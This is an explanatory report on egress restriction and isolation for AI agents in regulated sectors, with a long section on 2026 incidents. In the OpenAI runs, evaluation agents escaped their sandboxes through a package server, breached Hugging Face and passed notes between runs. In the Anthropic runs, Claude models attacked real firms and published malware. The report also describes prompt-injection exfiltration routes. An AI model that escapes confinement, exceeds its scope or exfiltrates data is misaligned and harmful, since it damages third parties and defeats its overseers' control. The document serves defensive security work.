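# Network isolation and egress restriction for AI agents in regulated critical sectors

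## How an AI agent reaches other systems, and how that reach is limited

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or using other systems. This requires connections, and a firm that runs agents has to decide which computers, services and internet addresses the agents may reach. Network isolation keeps an agent's machine apart from other machines. Egress restriction limits egress, the traffic that the agent's machine sends to other systems inside or outside the firm.

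Banks and power companies used network isolation and egress restriction long before language models existed. A conventional payment program opens the same few connections every night because a programmer wrote them in. An agent's connections instead depend on the text its model produces as it runs, which in turn depends on whatever input the model has just received.

A sector is critical if its failure would soon endanger people or stop other sectors from working. Examples include electricity, water, telecoms, banking and payments, and hospitals. The US government lists sixteen such sectors, and the European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 has a similar list. A sector is regulated if a public authority supervises its firms, can demand proof of their controls and can penalise them. Banking, telecoms and electricity are usually both. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption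 of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, the advice about tasks would rule out the example that follows.

### One request, step by step

An agent at an imaginary bank reconciles payments. Every night it compares the payments received with the entries in the bank's ledger and opens a ticket for staff wherever the two do not match. It needs only a hosted model (a language model that runs on its provider's computers), a copy of the ledger and the bank's ticketing system.

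*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the software developer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." At the bank, a schedule starts the loop. An ordinary program, the runtime, assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the night's task, and sends the list to the model. The model runs in the provider's data centre, so data leaves the bank before the agent looks anything up.

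The model replies with text, which can include a structured request for a tool, such as a ledger search with an amount and a date filled in. The model itself runs nothing, according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The runtime extracts the request from the reply and runs the tool, which is code on one of the bank's machines. Nothing connects to the ledger copy until the tool runs.

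The tool has the ledger copy's name but needs its numerical address, so it queries the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into addresses. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, notes that a firm can also enforce its security policy during this lookup. Refusing to look up unapproved names stops many connections before they start, though code that already has a numerical address can skip the lookup. Lookups can also leak data. A query for a made-up name containing an account balance is passed on to whoever runs that domain.

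Once it has the address, the tool sends its request, usually with a password or key attached. Data can travel in the body of the request, in its headers or in the web address. The runtime adds the reply to the message list and sends the whole list to the model again. A ledger entry that the tool fetched inside the bank therefore goes out to the model's provider on the next turn. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

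| Connection | Where the other end sits | What the agent sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider's data centre | Instructions, the task, and every ledger entry and payment reference read so far | Text, or a request for a tool |
| Ledger copy | Inside the bank | A search by date, amount or account | Matching entries, read-only |
| Ticketing system | Inside the bank | A description of the mismatch | A ticket number |

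Some tools run outside the bank's network. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. If the bank leaves server-side web search switched on, its agent can query the open web while the bank's logs record only traffic to the model. The bank therefore has to limit the agent's reach both in its network settings and in the tools it requests from the provider.

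### Why outgoing traffic matters most

Most firms built their firewalls to keep strangers out. An agent is already inside, and it opens its connections from there.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The combination is dangerous because language models follow instructions in the text they process and cannot reliably tell an operator's instructions from a stranger's. Planting instructions in such text is called prompt injection. Willison listed more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had used it to extract data. The vendors usually fixed these flaws by blocking the route used to send data out.

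The reconciliation agent has the first two of Willison's ingredients by design. A European bank transfer has a reference field where the payer can write up to 140 characters of free text. Suppose an attacker sends one cent to an account at the bank and writes an instruction in that field to send the day's ledger entries to a web address. The agent has to read the reference to reconcile the payment. If the model follows the instruction and the agent's tools can reach that address, the attacker gets the entries without accessing the bank's network.

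Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports how often injection attacks succeeded against one of the company's earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7. On a benchmark, single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in around 5–6% of cases. Making 100 attempts through one-cent payments would cost an attacker one euro. An attacker who got no feedback from the bank could not adapt as the testers did, so the success rate would probably be lower, but not zero.

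Anthropic also reports a much worse result from an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the defences inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, namely a block on the outgoing request and file permissions that kept Claude from reading the credentials.

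Removing any one of Willison's three ingredients breaks the attack. The reconciliation agent needs the ledger, which is private data, and has to read what payers write, so the remaining option is to restrict its ability to send data out. Willison (2026) argues that this is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. He was writing about Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that works on the same principle. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker but does not keep injected instructions out of the material ChatGPT reads.

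Egress limits therefore protect secrecy much more than the correctness of the agent's work. A poisoned payment reference could still lead the agent to mark a fraudulent payment as matched, even if it uses only permitted connections. The bank has to catch such errors another way, for instance by having a second system check a sample of the matches.

### From written instructions to an air gap

Methods for limiting an agent's reach can be ordered roughly from weakest to strictest, and firms usually combine several. This order assumes competent setup, because a strict method set up carelessly can protect less than a looser one set up well.

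The weakest control is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to contact only the model, the ledger copy and the ticketing system. It is easy to add and reduces ordinary mistakes, but it does not enforce anything. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such guidance, so text that arrives later can override it. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must check before anything runs. With only the prompt instruction in place, the bank in the one-cent payment example would be relying on the model to rank the bank's sentence above the attacker's.

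Human approval can supplement network restrictions, but it is likely to work better for new destinations than for every connection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list network egress among the actions a person should approve. However, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention to each as the number grew. If every connection needed approval, an agent that calls its model at every step overnight would generate thousands of requests. This agent should almost never need a new destination, so a reviewer might read those requests before approving them.

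The first real barrier is an allowlist behind an egress proxy. An allowlist names the destinations, and sometimes the request types, that an agent may use. An egress proxy is a server that all outgoing requests must pass through, where they are checked, logged and either permitted or refused. Together they enforce default deny, which blocks every connection not expressly permitted. The reconciliation agent's allowlist has three entries. It is easy to omit a necessary entry, and Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, warns that a strict list can cut a coding agent off from its own model. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar arrangement for its Codex coding agent. Internet access is off by default, and a customer who turns it on can restrict both the domains and the request types, for example to requests that only fetch data. Even a fetch request can carry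 a stolen number in the address it asks for, so the list of domains provides most of the protection.

The proxy protects only if traffic cannot go around it. Anthropic notes in its guidance on deploying agents securely that some programs ignore their proxy settings and connect directly, so the firewall has to block every outgoing route except the one to the proxy. Pirch and colleagues showed the risk of partial coverage by attacking four open-source personal assistants in their recommended settings. IronClaw had an allowlist for its tools, but the researchers still got it to fetch arbitrary web pages. Only NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a container behind a filtering gateway, withstood that attack. All four sent messages to people they should not have contacted. A bank would configure its software more strictly, but it could easily make the same mistake of filtering the web tool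 and missing the messaging tool.

A working allowlist is enough in the case of the one-cent payment. When the tool tries to connect to the attacker's address, the proxy blocks the connection and the log records the attempt. The bank has had a contained incident, meaning that an agent took an unwanted action but its effects stayed within the limits set for the agent. "Contained incident" is a working description with no legal force, whereas a reportable incident is an event that meets a legal threshold for notifying a regulator, a customer or the public.

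An allowlist does not stop an agent from sending data to an attacker through a permitted address. A security researcher outside Anthropic demonstrated this with Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran behind a proxy that permitted traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because permitting an address permits everything the service there can do.

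The reconciliation agent has the same weakness, since the hosted model is on its list too. A credential proxy, which holds passwords and keys and adds them to requests so that the agent never has them, removes much of this weakness. If the proxy also rejects any request that already contains a key, the agent can't send data to a stranger's account. Anthropic's fix for Cowork did much the same. The bank could go further by allowing only requests that send messages to the model and refusing file uploads. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make these checks. By default, many proxies check only the destination's name, which the sending program supplies and can disguise. The ticketing system needs similar care, because data can also leave through it if it emails tickets to customers or suppliers. Written allowlist policies have weaknesses too, such as entries that nobody removes.

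Segmentation divides a firm's network into zones with controlled crossings between them. The bank gives the agent its own zone, with one crossing to the ledger copy, one to the ticketing system and no route to the public internet. The agent reaches the hosted model over a private connection, a link between the bank's network and the provider's cloud that does not cross the public internet. A mistake in the allowlist therefore doesn't expose the agent to the whole internet. Segmentation also protects the rest of the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that an attacker takes over through a third-party scheduling component. Because the network is poorly segmented, the attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In the imaginary bank, the system that releases payments should be in a different zone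 from the agent that reconciles them.

A private connection to a hosted model changes the network route but still sends the provider every ledger entry the agent reads. The Cowork attack would also work over a private link that accepted any customer's key.

Some sectors have their own versions of segmentation. South Korean law requires financial firms to keep their internal systems apart from the internet, a rule known as network separation. Telecoms operators guard the management plane, the systems and connections they use to configure their networks. Power companies and factories separate office computers from operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as substations, pumps and production lines.

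A sandbox is a restricted environment that runs an agent's code apart from other systems. In its strict form, it has no outside access. Anthropic describes a container with networking switched off, in which even a name lookup fails. An agent's runtime could not reach a hosted model from inside such a sandbox, so the runtime stays outside and calls the model, while the code that the model writes runs inside. Anthropic rebuilt Cowork this way after finding that a fault in the sealed environment left the whole product unusable.

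For the bank, this means copying the night's ledger extract into the sandbox, running the model's matching script there and taking out a file of mismatches. Even a script written by an attacker has nowhere to send the data. The runtime outside the sandbox keeps its three connections, so it still needs the allowlist. The sandbox also needs limits on file access. Anthropic argues that without them a compromised agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Ordinary containers share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there could let code out. Virtual machines make this harder because they run their own operating system. However, the bank's security staff may be unable to monitor activity inside a virtual machine with software that runs on the host.

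A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, typically an optical link with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. A diode from the live ledger to the agent's copy lets entries reach the copy but lets nothing back, so no error or attack on the agent's side can alter the bank's real accounts through that link. If the only connection to the agent's zone is a diode pointing inward, data can't leave the zone, but the agent can't use a hosted model either, since a model call needs both a request and a reply. The bank would have to run a model inside the zone and find another way to get the tickets out. In both arrangements, the text in the one-cent payment still passes through with the legitimate entries. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a software arrangement with a similar aim, in which ChatGPT browses only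 stored copies of web pages while in Lockdown Mode, so that no live request leaves the company's network.

An air gap means that a system has no network connection to the outside. The bank would run the model on its own hardware in a closed room, and staff would carry the ledger extract in and the list of mismatches out on disk. This would prevent theft over a network, but someone could still walk out with the data, and malicious software can come in on the disk. Investigators believe the Stuxnet worm reached the machines that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges this way. A poisoned payment reference would also corrupt the results despite the air gap. An agent that needs a hosted model cannot be completely air-gapped. Its realistic options are a tight allowlist, a separate zone, a sandbox for the code, and perhaps a diode between the live ledger and the copy.

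### Agents that come from outside

All of these limits apply to a firm's own agents. Firms also try to block other people's agents, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to check a balance, a price-comparison service that collects interest rates, or an attacker's agent that looks for weak passwords. News that a bank "blocks AI agents" can refer to either practice, and the two have little in common technically. With outside agents, the bank can only control access to its own systems, through login checks, request limits, software that detects automated visitors, and terms of use. It does not choose the agent's model, write its instructions or own the network it runs on.

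Blocking outside agents would not have stopped the one-cent payment, which came in through the payment system like any other. An allowlist for the reconciliation agent would not stop a stranger's agent from logging in to the bank's website with a customer's real password.

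## The 2026 incidents in which test environments were not isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. The agents should have been running in sandboxes with no internet access. Both companies relied on arrangements that regulated firms also use. OpenAI gave its agents one filtered route out, and Anthropic trusted a contractor to provide a sealed environment.

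Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems. They run these tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they turn off many of the safeguards that the commercial version would have so that they can measure the model's full ability. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An agent with those instructions is far more likely to attack something than an agent that reconciles payments. The incidents are therefore useful for studying how isolation fails, but they are little help in estimating how often a bank's agent would misbehave.

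### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous agent system broke into part of the company's production systems over a weekend and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not know who was running the agent system. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model running on its own machines. A bank that uses only hosted models could face the same refusals during an incident.

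Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, and their code ran in containers without a direct internet connection. Programming often requires packages, which are ready-made software that developers download from public registries, so OpenAI let the containers contact one internal server, in effect an allowlist with one entry. The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that fetches packages from the registries and keeps copies. Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could download them.

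The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to make the server contact other internet addresses for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 9 July an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

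Once online, agents searched for the answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might store them. They found passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had left in public, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

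Another failure required no software flaw. OpenAI had put a barrier between its agents and the internet, but it had not separated the agents from each other on its Artifactory server. Many containers had the same password for that server, which let them store files as well as fetch packages. From May onwards, agents in separate runs used it to leave each other notes, although OpenAI meant those runs to be independent. An agent that found a way out could share it with the others.

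### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and reports three incidents across six of those runs. All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

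In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, so in four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

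On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed the incident because Anthropic had used an agent to find the relevant transcripts faster, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

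Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case from the same summer in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. The case was therefore not a fifth isolation failure. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

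### A broken barrier and a missing one

The faults in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents need different tests because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas the environments Anthropic used had none.

A short script could detect missing network isolation in seconds. Before the agent starts, the script tries to look up an outside hostname and connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox, and the run goes ahead only if both attempts fail. The script should run on every machine the agent can reach, including the practice targets, and again before each session because settings change. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem. A bank that rents a sandbox from a supplier can run this script itself instead of relying on the supplier's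 description.

OpenAI's environment would probably have passed the same check, since direct connections did fail. Finding its weakness required looking at Artifactory, the package server. For each service on an allowlist, a firm can ask what that service can connect to and whether it stores files as well as supplying them. Answering those questions before any agent ran would have revealed that the package server had its own route to the internet and that separate runs could leave files for each other. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws, which someone would have had to find by attacking the server.

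Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out how its testing partners should now check a sandbox before an evaluation. The model about to be tested first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants this trial to be long as well, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and a flaw that an agent finds once in a thousand attempts would probably not show up in ten.

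OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, but even a long trial cannot prove that no flaw remains. It is safer to assume that the permitted service will eventually fail and to limit what an attacker could do with it. If OpenAI's network had let Artifactory contact only the few registries it needed, control of the server would have been much less useful to the agents. Some risk would have remained because public registries accept uploads, as the PyPI incident showed. A stricter design copies approved packages onto a server with no internet connection and gives the agents read-only access to it.

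### How long discovery took

| Event | Date | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | An OpenAI team notices in late May | Days, but OpenAI does not cut off Artifactory until 20 July |
| Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion between 13 and 16 July | Two to five days |
| The same intrusion | 11 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents on 20 July | Nine days |
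| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Anthropic, 24 July | About three months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 incident | January | Anthropic, August | About seven months |

OpenAI had several warnings and misjudged them. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was systematically probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the Artifactory server, and an investigation the next day found that the agents had administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)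 acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about unusual use of internal credentials led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account.

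Anthropic's delays were longer because it had less monitoring. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Isolation should make this kind of monitoring easier. A connection to an unfamiliar address means little on a normal office network, but in an environment that should have no outside traffic, one successful connection is enough to justify stopping the run. A network alarm also does not depend on the model's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude had written repeatedly that the environment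 was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI, however, says its own version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Operational error or the models' own reasoning

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that Claude had been instructed to break into a system and falsely assured that nothing it could reach was real. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

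By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. On 9 September it identified the two faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company also withdrew part of its July account because it now thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

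The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to new copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to identify the results as coming from a real system. The false statement in the prompt therefore cannot fully explain the attack.

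The research model stopped its attack, but in most reruns it continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clear instructions about scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to expect that they would have stopped Mythos 5.

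Newer models do better but are still not safe to leave unconfined. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is hard to dispute, because Claude used an open connection and did not break out of anything. Operational failure explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where agents defeated a working control. OpenAI attributes their persistence partly to tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message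 board. Training had also rewarded some earlier cases in which a model got its answer by probing the systems around it. A few agents refused to take part after reading the board.

Firms that buy commercial agents get safeguards that these tests lacked. OpenAI later found that adding the standard instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, agents can also get around restrictions outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic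 judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The link-shortening cases are the most relevant to egress restriction because a limit inside one tool may cover only the address that the agent types in, whereas an egress proxy can check both the shortened link and the site it leads to.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It later restarted the internal evaluations with a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into more strongly isolated sandboxes.

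External evaluations resumed under new requirements for any organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default the sandbox may connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Partners must verify this configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and monitor the run live so they can end it. Prompts must state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. If a factual statement is wrong, as it was in Irregular's environments, the agent has no instruction to stay within the limits.

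In early April, before the July discoveries, Anthropic also began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The work included setting the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but it missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A bank could repeat this mistake by applying default deny only to its own network while a supplier runs the bank's agents elsewhere.

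In October Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access from workloads in the affected research environment on 20 July, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI's technical report describes the replacement design, in which high-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network rules. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models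 it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

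## How banks limit what their own agents can reach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several US banks set up internal teams to find out whether their own agents could get round restrictions in a similar way. Large and mid-sized banks are now tightening their controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 23 November. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the report, adds that no bank has had such an incident so far and that all the major US banks use agents, in areas such as wealth management and payments.

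Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and had only one for some of the measures. However, most of the measures it reported have a rough equivalent in JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, a letter of 22 July that sets out eight practices for governing agents. The letter responds to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries and asked in 2026 for comments on draft practices for using AI.

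| Measure | Reuters' sources | Closest practice in JPMorganChase's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems | Four | Segmentation and containment boundaries for higher-risk agents |
| Keeping test environments apart from production | Two | None |
| Narrower credentials and permissions | Two | The least access that an agent needs for its approved purpose |
| Including agents in identity management | Two | An identifier for each agent and a record of who approved it |
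| Keeping passwords and records out of reach | One | Records that show who authorised each important action |
| Limiting running time | One | The ability to halt an agent, and checks against endless retries |
| Plans for working without the agent | One | Fallback or manual processes for critical services |

The letter came one day after OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, so JPMorganChase had probably worked out most of these practices earlier. The News International also reports that some of the access controls already existed and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. It is unclear how far this work has progressed, because the letter mostly lists things that firms "should consider" and says that many practices "remain nascent".

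### Separation, permissions and identity

Separation from critical systems has the most support, with four sources. The reconciliation agent at the imaginary bank has no route to the system that releases payments, but the bank should still check what happens after the agent opens a ticket. If a ticket marked "duplicate payment" automatically starts a refund, the agent can move money indirectly. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) warns that individually authorised actions can combine to produce an unintended result. The bank could have an employee approve any refund that starts from a ticket.

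The same four sources said that banks are getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. The network log is of limited use for this because it shows only that the agent contacted the ledger copy, as it does every night. JPMorganChase's letter suggests watching the intermediate steps of a task, for instance to see whether an agent queries databases it does not need or reads customer records too widely. If the reconciliation agent searched through last year's payments or for one customer's name, that would be a warning sign, and the bank would find the search in the ledger copy's own query log.

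Banks are also keeping test environments isolated from the systems they use for daily operations, according to two sources. A test version of the reconciliation agent would have invented payments, a separate ticketing system and its own key for the hosted model. Testers could then put the malicious instruction from the one-cent payment into an invented reference field and watch what the agent does, without risking customers' data. JPMorganChase recommends this kind of test for riskier agents, to check whether someone can get them to exceed their authority. Realistic test data is difficult to get. If developers copy last month's real ledger into the test system, customers' records are then protected only by that system's weaker controls.

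Even a realistic test will miss things, because strangers write the payment references and testers cannot anticipate them all. The News International quotes Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist formerly of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. He says agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal, so banks are putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents in use.

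Network rules determine which computers an agent can contact, and credentials determine what it can do there. Two sources said that banks are narrowing the credentials they give agents and the activities they authorise. The reconciliation agent's password for the ledger copy should only let it read entries, ideally just those from the day it is reconciling. In the ticketing system, it needs to create tickets but not to close them or read tickets about other matters. If an attacker hijacked the agent, these limits would let them steal at most one day of the bank's payment history instead of all of it. JPMorganChase's letter goes further and proposes checking each action in context as the agent attempts it. Such a check would allow a ledger search during the nightly run but block the same search at noon.

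Another measure found in two sources is to bring agents into the bank's identity and access management programme, which records every account, what it may open and who is responsible for it. An agent without its own account may run under an employee's login, and the logs then show its actions as the employee's. The News International reports that banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. Detection is easier once the reconciliation agent has its own account, because any employee login from its machine is then suspicious.

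According to The News International, banks are treating agents more like employees. In its letter, JPMorganChase accepts that some of the controls look alike but advises against thinking of agents as "synthetic employees". The bank wants a named person to remain accountable for each agent. The comparison can also lead banks to trust agents too much. A bank can give staff fairly broad access partly because the threat of dismissal or prosecution deters theft, but these threats don't deter software.

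### Records, running time and shutdown

Only one of Reuters' sources described the remaining measures, so there is less reason to think that they are common.

Banks are moving passwords and activity records beyond their agents' reach. A credential proxy keeps passwords from the agents. Activity records need protection because an agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. OpenAI's agents, for example, got access to credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At the imaginary bank, the egress proxy, the ledger copy and the ticketing system should each send its log to a store that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The runtime's log is still useful because it contains the text that led the model to each step. But an attacker might control the runtime, so investigators should start from the egress proxy's log if the two differ.

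A limit on running time is easy to apply. If the nightly reconciliation normally takes two hours, the bank can end any run after three. The News International says banks also cap the amount of work an agent can do, to reduce its cost and the damage if it goes wrong. Limits like these would help most against the kind of persistence OpenAI's agents showed. They would do little against the one-cent payment, because sending out a day's ledger entries takes seconds.

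The bank also has to make sure that a run has fully ended, because an agent that can run code may have started other programs or scheduled a task for later. Banks are therefore reviewing kill switches, which disconnect a faulty or hijacked agent from other systems, and want to be able to identify any processes the agent created. Ending a run fully is simpler if the agent's code runs in a sandbox that the bank deletes after each run, because this also removes everything the code started inside it.

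Shutting down an agent can itself disrupt a bank. Reuters' source said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, which suggests agents already do significant work in those areas. JPMorganChase's letter, by contrast, treats the use of agents in critical services as a matter for the future.

The reconciliation agent would be fairly easy to replace for a few days. Staff could match the largest payments by hand and leave the rest to an older program that compares amounts and dates, if someone has kept it working. The bank might need this plan even if its own agent is working properly. JPMorganChase points out that an agent also depends on outside services, such as the model's provider, which can fail or change the model's behaviour with an update. The agent should then pause or hand the work to a person rather than retry repeatedly. After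 an attack, staff must also decide which of the agent's earlier matches they can trust, and they may have to recheck every match since the last run they know was sound.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Kill switches were chosen by 34%, and reporting AI failures to regulators by 38%. American Banker's headline for the survey, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates this result, because a bank can have a working kill switch and still be less prepared there than elsewhere.

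### When an attacker takes over a permitted tool

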